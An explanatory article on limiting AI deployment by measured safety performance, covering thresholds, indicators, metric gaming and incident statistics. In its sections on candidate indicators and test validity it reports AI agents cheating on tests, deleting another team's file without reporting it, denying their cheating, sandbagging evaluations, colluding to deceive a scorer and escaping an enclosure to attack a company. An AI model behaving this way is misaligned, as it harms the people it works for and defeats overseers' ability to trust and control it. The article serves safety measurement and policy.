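# Limits on AI deployment triggered by measured safety performance

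## What it means to tie AI deployment to measured safety

Some rules for artificial intelligence (AI) limit how much a system may be used based on how safely it has performed so far. A city that licenses driverless taxis, for example, might let an operator add cars only while injury crashes stay under a set rate per million miles. If crashes exceed that rate, the operator has to stop adding cars and either explain the crashes or change the software. What happens after that depends on how safely the cars drive over the next few months. The same kind of rule could apply to an AI system that reads hospital scans or processes benefit claims, provided somebody can count both the use and the harm.

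Part of this design already exists in vehicle engineering. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep safety performance indicators. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, each indicator is a metric with a threshold, and it tests one claim in the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that its product is safe enough. If the metric is on the wrong side of its threshold, the claim is false and someone has to respond. Deployment rules also tie how widely the system may run to that result.

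### The parts of the loop

Deployment scale is how widely people use a system, counted in vehicles, users, cases, places or permitted tasks. Exposure is the amount of use that accumulates at a given scale over time, such as miles driven or cases handled. Dividing the number of harmful events by the exposure gives a safety indicator, such as injuries per million miles. The threshold is the indicator value that triggers a stated response. The response changes the system or its scale, and the next measurement covers the system's performance after that change.

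A hypothetical taxi service has 200 driverless cars, each of which drives 4,000 miles a month. Its permit sets a threshold of 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, and the city checks the rate every quarter. In the first quarter the fleet covers 2.4 million miles and has three injury crashes, a rate of 1.25, so the city allows 300 cars. In the second quarter the 300 cars cover 3.6 million miles and have nine injury crashes, a rate of 2.5, which is above the threshold. Under the permit, the fleet now stays at 300 cars, and the company has 30 days to give the city an account of all nine crashes.

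Five of the nine crashes happened while a car was pulling over to let a passenger out. The company rewrites how its cars choose where to stop and installs the new software halfway through the third quarter. That quarter has seven crashes over another 3.6 million miles, a rate of 1.94 per million miles. This is under 2.0, but the permit sets a stricter threshold of 1.5 for lifting the freeze, so that a fleet with a rate near 2.0 doesn't switch in and out of restriction every three months. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. The fourth quarter has four crashes, a rate of 1.1. The freeze ends, the company expands to 400 cars, and the city starts counting again.

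Even this example, which is built to work, has two weaknesses. The first is that chance can cause a false alarm. A fleet whose true rate stayed at 1.25 would still have eight or more crashes, enough to cross the threshold, in about one quarter out of twelve. The second is delay. The city saw the second quarter's figure only after the quarter ended, and the new software reached the cars about six weeks later, with 300 cars on the road throughout. A long enough delay can make this kind of scheme swing between tightening and loosening.

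### Review, recalibration and limits on expansion

The company's account of its crashes, its software change and the freeze on its fleet are different kinds of response, with very different costs.

A review obliges people to look at what happened and decide whether it matters. It takes little enough effort that it can start on thin evidence. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, sketches one for warehouse robots, where the concern is jobs as much as safety. The review would begin if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 percent. Liu offers these numbers as illustrations and does not base them on data. A review can also end without any action. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes more generally that discovering a risk is different from acting on it,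 and Liu would not count a public statement or a preliminary consultation as a response.

Recalibration means adjusting the system, the indicator or the threshold after a review. Ratiu and colleagues list its forms under UL 4600 as new software or training data, a corrected safety case, and new indicators for unforeseen hazards. Changing the threshold is also recalibration, and it needs the most suspicion because a company that has just crossed a threshold has an interest in moving it.

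A limit on expansion keeps a deployment at its current scale. In the example, the freeze did not reduce the nine injury crashes a quarter that 300 cars were causing, but it prevented the increase to twelve that 400 cars would have brought at the same rate. A freeze is therefore a moderate measure, useful for allowing time for a review. If the existing level of harm is itself unacceptable, the operator has to cut back. The options Ratiu and colleagues describe range from lowering speeds to closing off parts of the map to grounding the whole fleet.

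Experts agree least about how an AI company should respond when a system exceeds a threshold. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society about 98 statements. Most thought the company should make it public that the threshold had been exceeded, but they did not agree on what it should do next.

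### Gates and triggers

A trigger restricts a system already in use when an indicator crosses a threshold. A gate requires evidence of safety before a system is deployed or expanded. In the taxi permit, the freeze at 2.5 was a trigger, and the rule that the rate must fall below 1.5 before the fleet could grow again was a gate.

Most public discussion of thresholds for advanced AI has been about gates. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the usual form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. Its example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would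 be very unlikely to steal it. The article calls the capability a "tripwire", but the rule works as a gate rather than a trigger because the developer runs the tests before release and no one has to be hurt for the rule to apply.

The best argument for having both comes from self-driving cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer who runs 10 billion miles of simulation, built on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and then completes 10 million miles of road tests without an incident. If some unusual situation arises at random, on average once in 100 million miles, there is about a 37 percent chance that the recorded driving doesn't include it and a 90 percent chance that the road tests never encountered it. One situation that rare hardly matters, but there may be a great many different ones, and together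 they would occur much more often.

So the developer faces a circular problem, because only large-scale use can settle how safe the car is, and the developer needs to know that to justify large-scale use. Koopman and Wagner propose accepting less certainty before deployment in exchange for much stricter monitoring afterwards. The developer still has to show, from testing and sound engineering, that it expects the car to be safe enough, and has to commit to acting on what it then learns from road use. Koopman and Wagner also point out that no one could afford to repeat a full road-testing campaign before every software update, so monitoring has to catch whatever an update breaks.

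Koopman and Wagner warn that a developer could abuse this arrangement by setting a low standard at the start and arguing that later updates will fix the bugs. They think even a small pilot needs a prior decision that the system is expected to be safe enough at that scale.

### What a threshold can be set on

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds on training compute, capability and estimated risk. All three can apply before anyone uses a system. A threshold on measured performance, like the one in the taxi permit, requires a record of the system's use.

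| Threshold on | Measured from | Available | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations in the training run | Before training, as a forecast | Picking out models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | Tests of what the model can do | Before release | Deciding when stronger safeguards are due |
| Estimated risk | Incident data, models of how harm could arise, expert judgment | Before release, with wide uncertainty | Helping to set capability thresholds |
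| Measured performance | Harmful events counted over real use | After release, once exposure is large enough | Reviewing, adjusting or limiting a system in use |

Compute is the easiest measure to take but the least directly related to harm. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues approve of using compute as a first filter in this way, but not as a basis for deciding whether a model may go ahead. Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists, who widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

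Since then the measure has become weaker. Developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a threshold on training does not capture this. Better training methods also weaken the measure. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and warned that a cutoff at that level could miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic has recommended a cutoff of 10²⁵ since June.

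OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after that stage. But pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

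A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer must have stronger safeguards. Developers can test for it directly, and company safety frameworks mostly use this kind of threshold. It applies only where someone has written it down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a demanding hacking test in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classed it as "High" under its own framework and introduced the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in 6 of 10 runs, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking ability, so no protocol under it applied and any restrictions were voluntary.

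In principle, a threshold on estimated risk is the best kind available before release, because it sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. Other industries use such thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, put the acceptable chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues say they think risk estimates for advanced AI are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the estimates depend heavily on expert judgment. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. An OECD.AI article with the same title, about a discussion connected with the AI Action Summit, records the objection that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds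 were first debated.

None of these can show how people actually use the system. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss circumstances after deployment that change a system's effect on society. Measured performance reflects those circumstances because it is based on what happens when people use the system.

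### The case for such schemes, and the basic difficulty

A scheme tied to measured performance relies on how a system has performed instead of on forecasts. Before launch, the taxi company and its critics could only argue about whether the cars would be safe. After 2.4 million miles, they had a rough measure of the cars' safety. After a year, they also knew that the cars had trouble pulling over, a problem they could discover without anyone having predicted it.

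Fixing the response in advance also matters, because by the time an indicator looks bad, the company has customers, investors and probably a faster-growing rival. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies then have strong incentives to argue that the risk was acceptable all along. A threshold agreed beforehand makes that argument harder to win. It may also be easier to agree on, because someone who is sure the system is safe can accept a limit they expect never to apply. The Carnegie Endowment makes this point about capability gates, and it applies to triggers too.

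The same commitment gives the company a reason to keep the number down, which it can do by driving easier routes or classifying injuries in its own favor. Counted events are harder to manipulate than expert estimates, but the company usually does the counting, so Liu wants records that outsiders can audit.

A more serious difficulty is that injuries per million miles is a lagging indicator, which registers a problem only after someone has been hurt. Koopman and Wagner argue that no developer who suspects its cars are unsafe should wait for several fatal crashes before acting. They recommend also investigating near misses, which are usually much more common than crashes and so reveal problems sooner. UL 4600 likewise does not accept lagging indicators alone and requires leading ones, which tend to change before harm occurs. These measures give earlier warning, but they still rely on the system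 getting into dangerous situations on public roads.

Another problem with waiting is the Collingridge dilemma, which Liu takes from older literature on technology. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it may be too embedded to change. A city that depends on 5,000 driverless taxis will find it harder to take them off the road than a city with 50.

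These objections matter more for some harms than for others. Taxi crashes happen one at a time, so a city can learn from early crashes in time to prevent later ones. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, the first event could be the catastrophe. A trigger set on deaths would then be useless, and nearly all the protection would have to come from the gate, with monitoring of attempted misuse as a backup.

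A metric past its threshold shows that a claim in the safety case is false, but a metric within its threshold doesn't prove that the system is safe. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the claim can still be false, because no one can attach an indicator to everything that might go wrong. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves by recording every loss that occurs without prior warning from any lower-level indicator.

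## Choosing what to measure

A trigger can respond only to what somebody measures. If a city counts only injuries, its rule will miss driverless cars that block ambulances. If a hospital tracks average accuracy, it may overlook the one ward where its AI scan reader has stopped working. The company that supplies the AI also knows what is being measured, and it can improve that number without reducing the danger.

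### Counts, rates and exposure

Suppose a fleet of cars has 10 incidents in 10 million miles one year and 15 in 20 million miles the next. A trigger set at 12 incidents a year would fire in the second year because the fleet drove more, even though the incident rate fell by a quarter, from 1.0 to 0.75 per million miles.

The count still matters, because five more incidents happened than the year before. A rate threshold has the opposite weakness, because a fleet that grows tenfold while its incident rate halves causes five times the harm without ever crossing the threshold. A rule for deciding whether a system is fit to expand should use a rate. A rule meant to cap total harm to the public needs a count, and that purpose should be written into the rule, or people will read a crossing as evidence that the system has got worse.

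A rate also depends on the unit of exposure, such as attempts or people. In November 2026, 4,508 people took part in a contest to get AI models past their safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent. But 1,179 of the participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. The rate per attempt describes how safeguards handle a typical hostile message, but the rate per person is more relevant where one success is enough to do serious harm.

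### Averages that hide a hazard

A fleet of self-driving cars might have 0.8 incidents per million miles on ordinary roads, where it drives 95 percent of its miles, and 4.8 around roadworks, where it drives the other 5 percent. Its average would be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 4.8 = 1.0. This would not trigger a limit set at 1.1, even though the incident rate is six times as high around roadworks and 24 percent of the incidents happen there.

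The average can also change when the driving hasn't. If roadworks increase to 10 percent of miles driven, the rate rises to 1.2 and the trigger fires. The company would then look for a fault in its latest software and find none.

The remedy is to measure separately wherever engineers have reason to expect a difference, such as by road type, weather, hospital or patient group. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, notes that hospital algorithms frequently fail on patient populations unlike those in their training data, and a national average could easily hide these failures. But each slice has less exposure, so chance affects its rate more. In 20 million miles, this fleet would have only about five incidents around roadworks. A regulator should therefore pick a few slices in advance. With enough slices, someone searching afterwards can always find one that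 looks alarming or reassuring.

### Severity, near misses and early warning

Leading indicators such as near misses and hard stops give earlier warning than injury counts, but they are useful only as far as they predict harm. If a fleet has one injury crash and 200 hard stops per million miles, a doubling of hard stops will be obvious long before a doubling of crashes.

A company could use that ratio to weight near misses, counting each hard stop as 1/200 of an expected crash. But the ratio is specific to the software version it was measured on. A new version that brakes earlier might cause more hard stops and fewer crashes, while one tuned for passengers' comfort might do the reverse, so the company has to recheck the ratio after each major update. It can also use the record that Ratiu and colleagues recommend, of losses that came without warning. If crashes keep happening with no earlier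 rise in hard stops, hard stops are the wrong indicator.

Severity needs weights too, and the choice of weights can determine the result. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports from users of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It grades 1,468 of the incidents as negligible, 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If negligible incidents count as 0, minor ones as 1, significant ones as 10 and severe ones as 100, the severe incidents make up 62 percent of the total score. With weights of 0, 1, 3 and 10, they make up 27 percent.

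With a single weighted score, a company could also offset a severe incident by preventing enough minor ones (100 on the steeper scale). It seems safer to track deaths and other irreversible harms with a separate indicator, and to use the weighted score only for following trends.

### Who counts, and what goes unreported

The operator usually counts the incidents because it owns the sensors and the logs. Suppose a fleet has 30 incidents in 20 million miles, a true rate of 1.5 per million miles, but the operator reports only 60 percent of them. The measured rate is 0.9, which is below a threshold of 1.0. Another fleet has a true rate of 1.2, but its operator reports 90 percent of incidents, so its measured rate is 1.08, which exceeds the threshold. The regulator then restricts the safer and more honest company and lets the other one grow.

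The share of errors that goes unreported changes over time. If it were constant and known, the regulator could allow for it by lowering the threshold. For example, ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its problem-reporting network in August 2026 to capture AI errors in patient care, and called for more data on them (ECRI, 2026). If the appeal works, reports will rise even if care gets no worse. Such reports are good for finding problems, but they are a poor basis for a trigger until the reporting rate stabilizes.

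A second source can help estimate how many incidents the first one missed. Suppose the operator lists 18 incidents, the police list 10, and six appear on both lists. The operator recorded six of the ten police incidents, or 60 percent. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 30. This assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Serious crashes tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

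No single party should control the whole count. The operator's systems can log events automatically, including those the operator thinks unimportant. The regulator should define which events to count, and an outside auditor should check samples of the raw logs against police, hospital or insurance records.

### What the FDA asked, and what followed

Medical regulators are still working out what to measure. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for advice on measuring AI devices in real use (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that manufacturers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods that are not meant to predict behavior in a changing clinic. New patients, equipment or clinical habits can make a device less accurate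 after approval, a problem known as drift.

The FDA asked which metrics people use, how they weight them, what period and records they draw on, and what prompts a closer look. It also asked how they define a decline in performance and respond to it. These questions cover most of what a designer of triggers would need to know. The FDA stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

Comments closed on December 1, 2025. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, again asking about monitoring after release. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that commenters gave the agency competing advice in more than 500 comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for the next 12 months include finishing its guidance on managing AI devices over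 their lifetime, which it published in draft in January 2025.

The FDA has also begun to pay for data on how AI devices perform in real use, through a monitoring contract that ECRI (2026) announced in December 2026. Yesil describes a project that recruits hospitals until March 2027, draws on about a year of data from devices in use, and includes public dashboards. More than 1,600 authorized AI devices are already available. Yesil calls the project infrastructure building rather than instant enforcement, which seems right, since hospitals will have to act on their own in the meantime. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they would notice a failure and who may switch a device off.

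### Candidate indicators for AI models

A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of miles driven, and people use it for thousands of different tasks. Three kinds of indicator are available now.

| Indicator | What people count | Exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harmful or unwanted acts in real use | Tasks or sessions, often known only to the developer | An unknown share goes unreported |
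| Safeguard failure rate | Attacks that obtain forbidden help | Attempts or attackers | Depends on the attackers' skill and persistence |
| Misconduct rate in agent tests | Runs in which an agent cheats or oversteps | Test runs | Tests may not resemble use |

Of the three, only incident reports come from real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild gathers its reports from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, sorts them with an AI classifier, and says they are unverified. Programmers dominate such sites, so failures that affect other people are probably underrepresented. The collection is useful for learning what goes wrong (622 of the reports involve destructive actions), but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many tasks people gave the agents.

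Testers measure safeguard failure rates by deliberately attacking the model. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The figures for biological weapons are 2.9 and 6.2 percent. Even at 1.4 percent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and some requests are harder than others, so a threshold should specify how many attempts the testers make.

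A safeguard's failure rate also means little without knowing what the model could do if the safeguard failed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies against a method that pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that if a model's dangerous ability reaches one threshold, its safeguards have to reach another. A 5 percent failure rate might be tolerable in a model with little ability in chemistry but unacceptable in one that could help someone carry out a poisoning.

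Misconduct tests give an agent an ordinary task and check whether it cheats. The best-known form of cheating is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work but defeats the purpose of the task. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking that covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward hacking benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

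Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, four open-weight models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent. Differences this large are informative, but smaller ones may not be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it is not possible to tell reliably whether the model is above or below a 5 percent threshold.

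These scores are averages too. A model could score 4 percent by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario out of 25. The two patterns need different fixes, and a company that uses agents for that one kind of task would want to know if the model always cheats on it. A low cheating score also doesn't predict how a model will handle other dangers. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

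The measured rate also depends heavily on how closely the runs are examined. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of hacking tests, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis examined 1,518 runs individually, covering 22 models and 23 tasks, and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs under ordinary instructions. The 0.3 percent figure is lower partly because it includes failed runs, but the 3.4 and 37.1 percent figures are both shares of successful runs. A permit that allows 5 percent misconduct therefore also has to specify how the runs are audited.

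Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to measure cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks and that most would not admit their cheating when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable. It instead proposes planting opportunities to cheat and using software to detect when models take them. This makes the count much more dependable, though it covers only the kinds of cheating that the designers planted.

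### Whether tests predict conduct in use

The FDA's doubt about fixed benchmarks also applies to these tests. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognize some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave better in the test than with a customer.

Agents also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record.

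In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A test of isolated agents could therefore find a cheating rate near 2 percent for a system that cheats far more often once a company deploys it in teams. Faisal recounts a similar case outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a hacking test exchanged more than 70,000 messages about deceiving the test's automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their enclosure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

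However, Anthropic research from August 2026, which Faisal also describes, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. A high score in a misconduct test is therefore a reason to worry about a model's conduct elsewhere, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety. To find out how much weaker, a developer could have auditors read a random sample of real sessions and compare the rate of misconduct with the same models' test scores. If the models that cheat most in tests also cheat most in use, regulators could use the tests as a leading indicator, even if the percentages don't match.

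### Improving the number without reducing the risk

Suppose the fleet that has trouble around roadworks drives 20 million miles and has 20 incidents, a rate of 1.0 per million miles. Its permit forbids adding cars while the rate is above 0.95. The company then starts running the same cars at night on quiet roads as well, which adds 20 million miles at 0.8 incidents per million. Its incidents rise from 20 to 36, but its rate falls to 0.9. The company may now add cars, even though they are as dangerous around roadworks as before.

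Measures of effort are just as easy to inflate. One safety metric Mehta proposes for AI developers counts the hours experts spend attacking a model, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. A company could add hours by repeating attacks that others had already exhausted, so Mehta would discount duplicated work.

Banking has long had this problem. A bank has to fund itself partly with capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses. The required amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Regulators publish standard weights, but they let some banks calculate their own with internal models. A lower estimate of risk reduces the capital a bank needs, and Mehta notes that banks have exploited this by choosing favorable assumptions. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded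 with an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure that the standard method gives.

Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $80 billion and the bank's own model puts them at $40 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank would need $6.4 billion of capital under the standard method and $3.2 billion under its model. The floor raises the model's $40 billion to $58 billion, so the bank needs $4.64 billion. Lowering the model's estimate to $30 billion would not reduce that requirement.

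The floor limits gaming but doesn't end it, because the bank can still cut its requirement by up to 27.5 percent through favorable assumptions. If its loans are as safe as its model estimates, the floor also makes it hold more capital than they need. The bank could then swap them for riskier loans with the same standard weight, and its requirement wouldn't rise until the model's figure passed $58 billion.

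A vehicle regulator could use the same kind of floor. If a company had 20 crashes in 20 million miles and blamed other drivers for 12 of them, its own rate would be 0.4 crashes per million miles, while the standard rate, which counts every crash, would be 1.0. A floor of 72.5 percent of the standard rate would make the official rate 0.725, which would exceed a threshold of 0.7 and trigger the limit despite the company's exclusions. There is no particular reason to use 72.5 percent for cars, though. The regulator would have to set the percentage by checking how often independent investigators agree with the company about blame.

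This floor would not address the night driving, because the extra miles lower the standard rate as well. An independent audit wouldn't catch it either, since every record is true. Audits can detect missing crashes and false classifications if the auditor can see the raw logs. Mehta adds that auditors of AI have less to check against than auditors of banks, because a model's capability has no balance sheet whose totals must agree.

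Auditors are also scarce in the AI industry, and they need customers. When Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, seven got zero for internal audit. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but according to Faisal it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator could reduce the pressure to win customers by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the work.

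Standard definitions solve the night driving problem if they fix the mix of roads as well as the meaning of a crash. If roadworks always count for 5 percent of the rate and ordinary roads for 95 percent, the fleet's figure stays at 1.0 however many quiet miles it adds. Mehta also wants companies to publish their own figure next to the standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap. But any fixed definition leaves something out. When Kouremetis gave models progressively stricter instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the test's own infrastructure. A definition that covered only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

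Using several indicators makes this kind of shift easier to spot. The night driving lowers the fleet's rate by 10 percent but raises the number of incidents by 80 percent, and anyone who follows both will ask why. If a company stops recording minor crashes, serious crashes will make up a suspiciously larger share of the total. But adding indicators also produces more false alarms, because each one can cross its threshold by chance. And indicators drawn from the same company's logs will all miss whatever the company leaves out, so at least one should come from records it doesn't control.

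## Setting the threshold

After deciding which events to count, a regulator still has to decide how many are too many. This is hard because incident counts vary by chance. A fleet that drives equally safely in May and June will usually have a different number of incidents in each month. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for that variation but low enough to be crossed when there is a real decline in safety.

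### False alarms and missed alarms

For rare events that happen independently, the Poisson distribution gives the size of these chance differences using only the average count, m. The chance of exactly k events is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and has 0.8 incidents per million miles averages 8 incidents a month. But it has exactly 8 in only 14 percent of months, and a month with 5 or 11 is not unusual.

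Suppose the city wants to know if the fleet's rate doubles to 1.6, and sets the trigger at 15 incidents a month. If the rate hasn't changed, the count will still reach 15 by chance in about 1.7 percent of months, or roughly once in five years. If the rate has doubled, the average is 16 and the count will reach 15 in about 63 percent of months. This second figure is called the power of the test. For a given amount of driving, raising the trigger reduces false alarms but also makes the test less likely to detect a doubling.

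A competitor with a tenth as many cars drives 1 million miles a month and has the same incident rate, so it averages 0.8 incidents a month. A trigger at 4 incidents gives false alarms in about 0.9 percent of months, but if the incident rate doubles, the trigger is reached in only about 8 percent of months.

| Miles a month | Normal average | Trigger at | Months with a false alarm | Months that catch a doubling |
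|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 | 12 | 11.2% | 87% |
| 10 million | 8 | 15 | 1.7% | 63% |
| 10 million | 8 | 18 | 0.2% | 34% |
| 1 million | 0.8 | 3 | 4.7% | 22% |
| 1 million | 0.8 | 4 | 0.9% | 8% |

No trigger works well for the small fleet on one month of data. Counting over ten months would give the small fleet the same figures as the large one, but the city would have to wait ten months for each answer.

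If the incident rate doubled, the large fleet would take 1.6 months on average to reach its monthly trigger of 15 and would have about 25 incidents in that time. The small fleet would take nearly 13 months to reach its trigger of 4 and would have about 20. The city therefore learns little about rare harms from a small deployment for a long time, though the deployment also does little harm in the meantime, while a large one exposes more people before anyone knows how safe it is. At 100 million miles a month, one month's count would make a doubling obvious, but that month would include about 80 extra incidents. The city could check a fleet that size every few days if it received crash reports that quickly.

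Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent, more than half of all alarms can be false. If the large fleet's rate doubles in one month out of 50, then 1,000 months include 20 bad ones, of which the trigger catches about 13. The 980 normal months produce about 17 false alarms. An alarm is enough to start a review, but a city that wants to take cars off the road should look for more evidence first.

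These figures also assume that the expected count is the same every month. If bad weather raises the average to 11 in half the months and mild weather lowers it to 5 in the others, the overall average is still 8, but false alarms occur in about 7 percent of months. A designer should therefore test a proposed trigger on real monthly counts as well as with the formula.

### What a clean record proves

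The rule of three limits how much credit an operator can get for having no incidents. If no event occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the Poisson distribution. When the average is 3 events, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, and it is lower for any higher average.

An AI agent that never deletes a user's files in 1,000 test runs could still do so in 3 of every 1,000 runs, which would mean 3,000 deletions a day at a million daily tasks. Utah uses a review of 250 cases for an AI system that renews prescriptions. If such a review finds no errors, the system's error rate could still be 1.2 percent.

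Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, because 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate. The bound also depends on how well people looked, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. If auditors notice only half of an AI system's errors, the bound rises to 6/n.

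A fleet may have driven enough miles to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but too few to show whether it has fewer serious ones. The driverless taxi company Waymo reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. Over that distance, a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A fleet no safer than that driver would have none about 30 percent of the time, so the absence of such crashes would be little evidence that a fleet was safer.

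Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

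That is the best case, since it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that cars are 20 percent safer than people takes about 5 billion miles for an even chance of success, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. More common events need far less driving:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
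|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate equal to the human one, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

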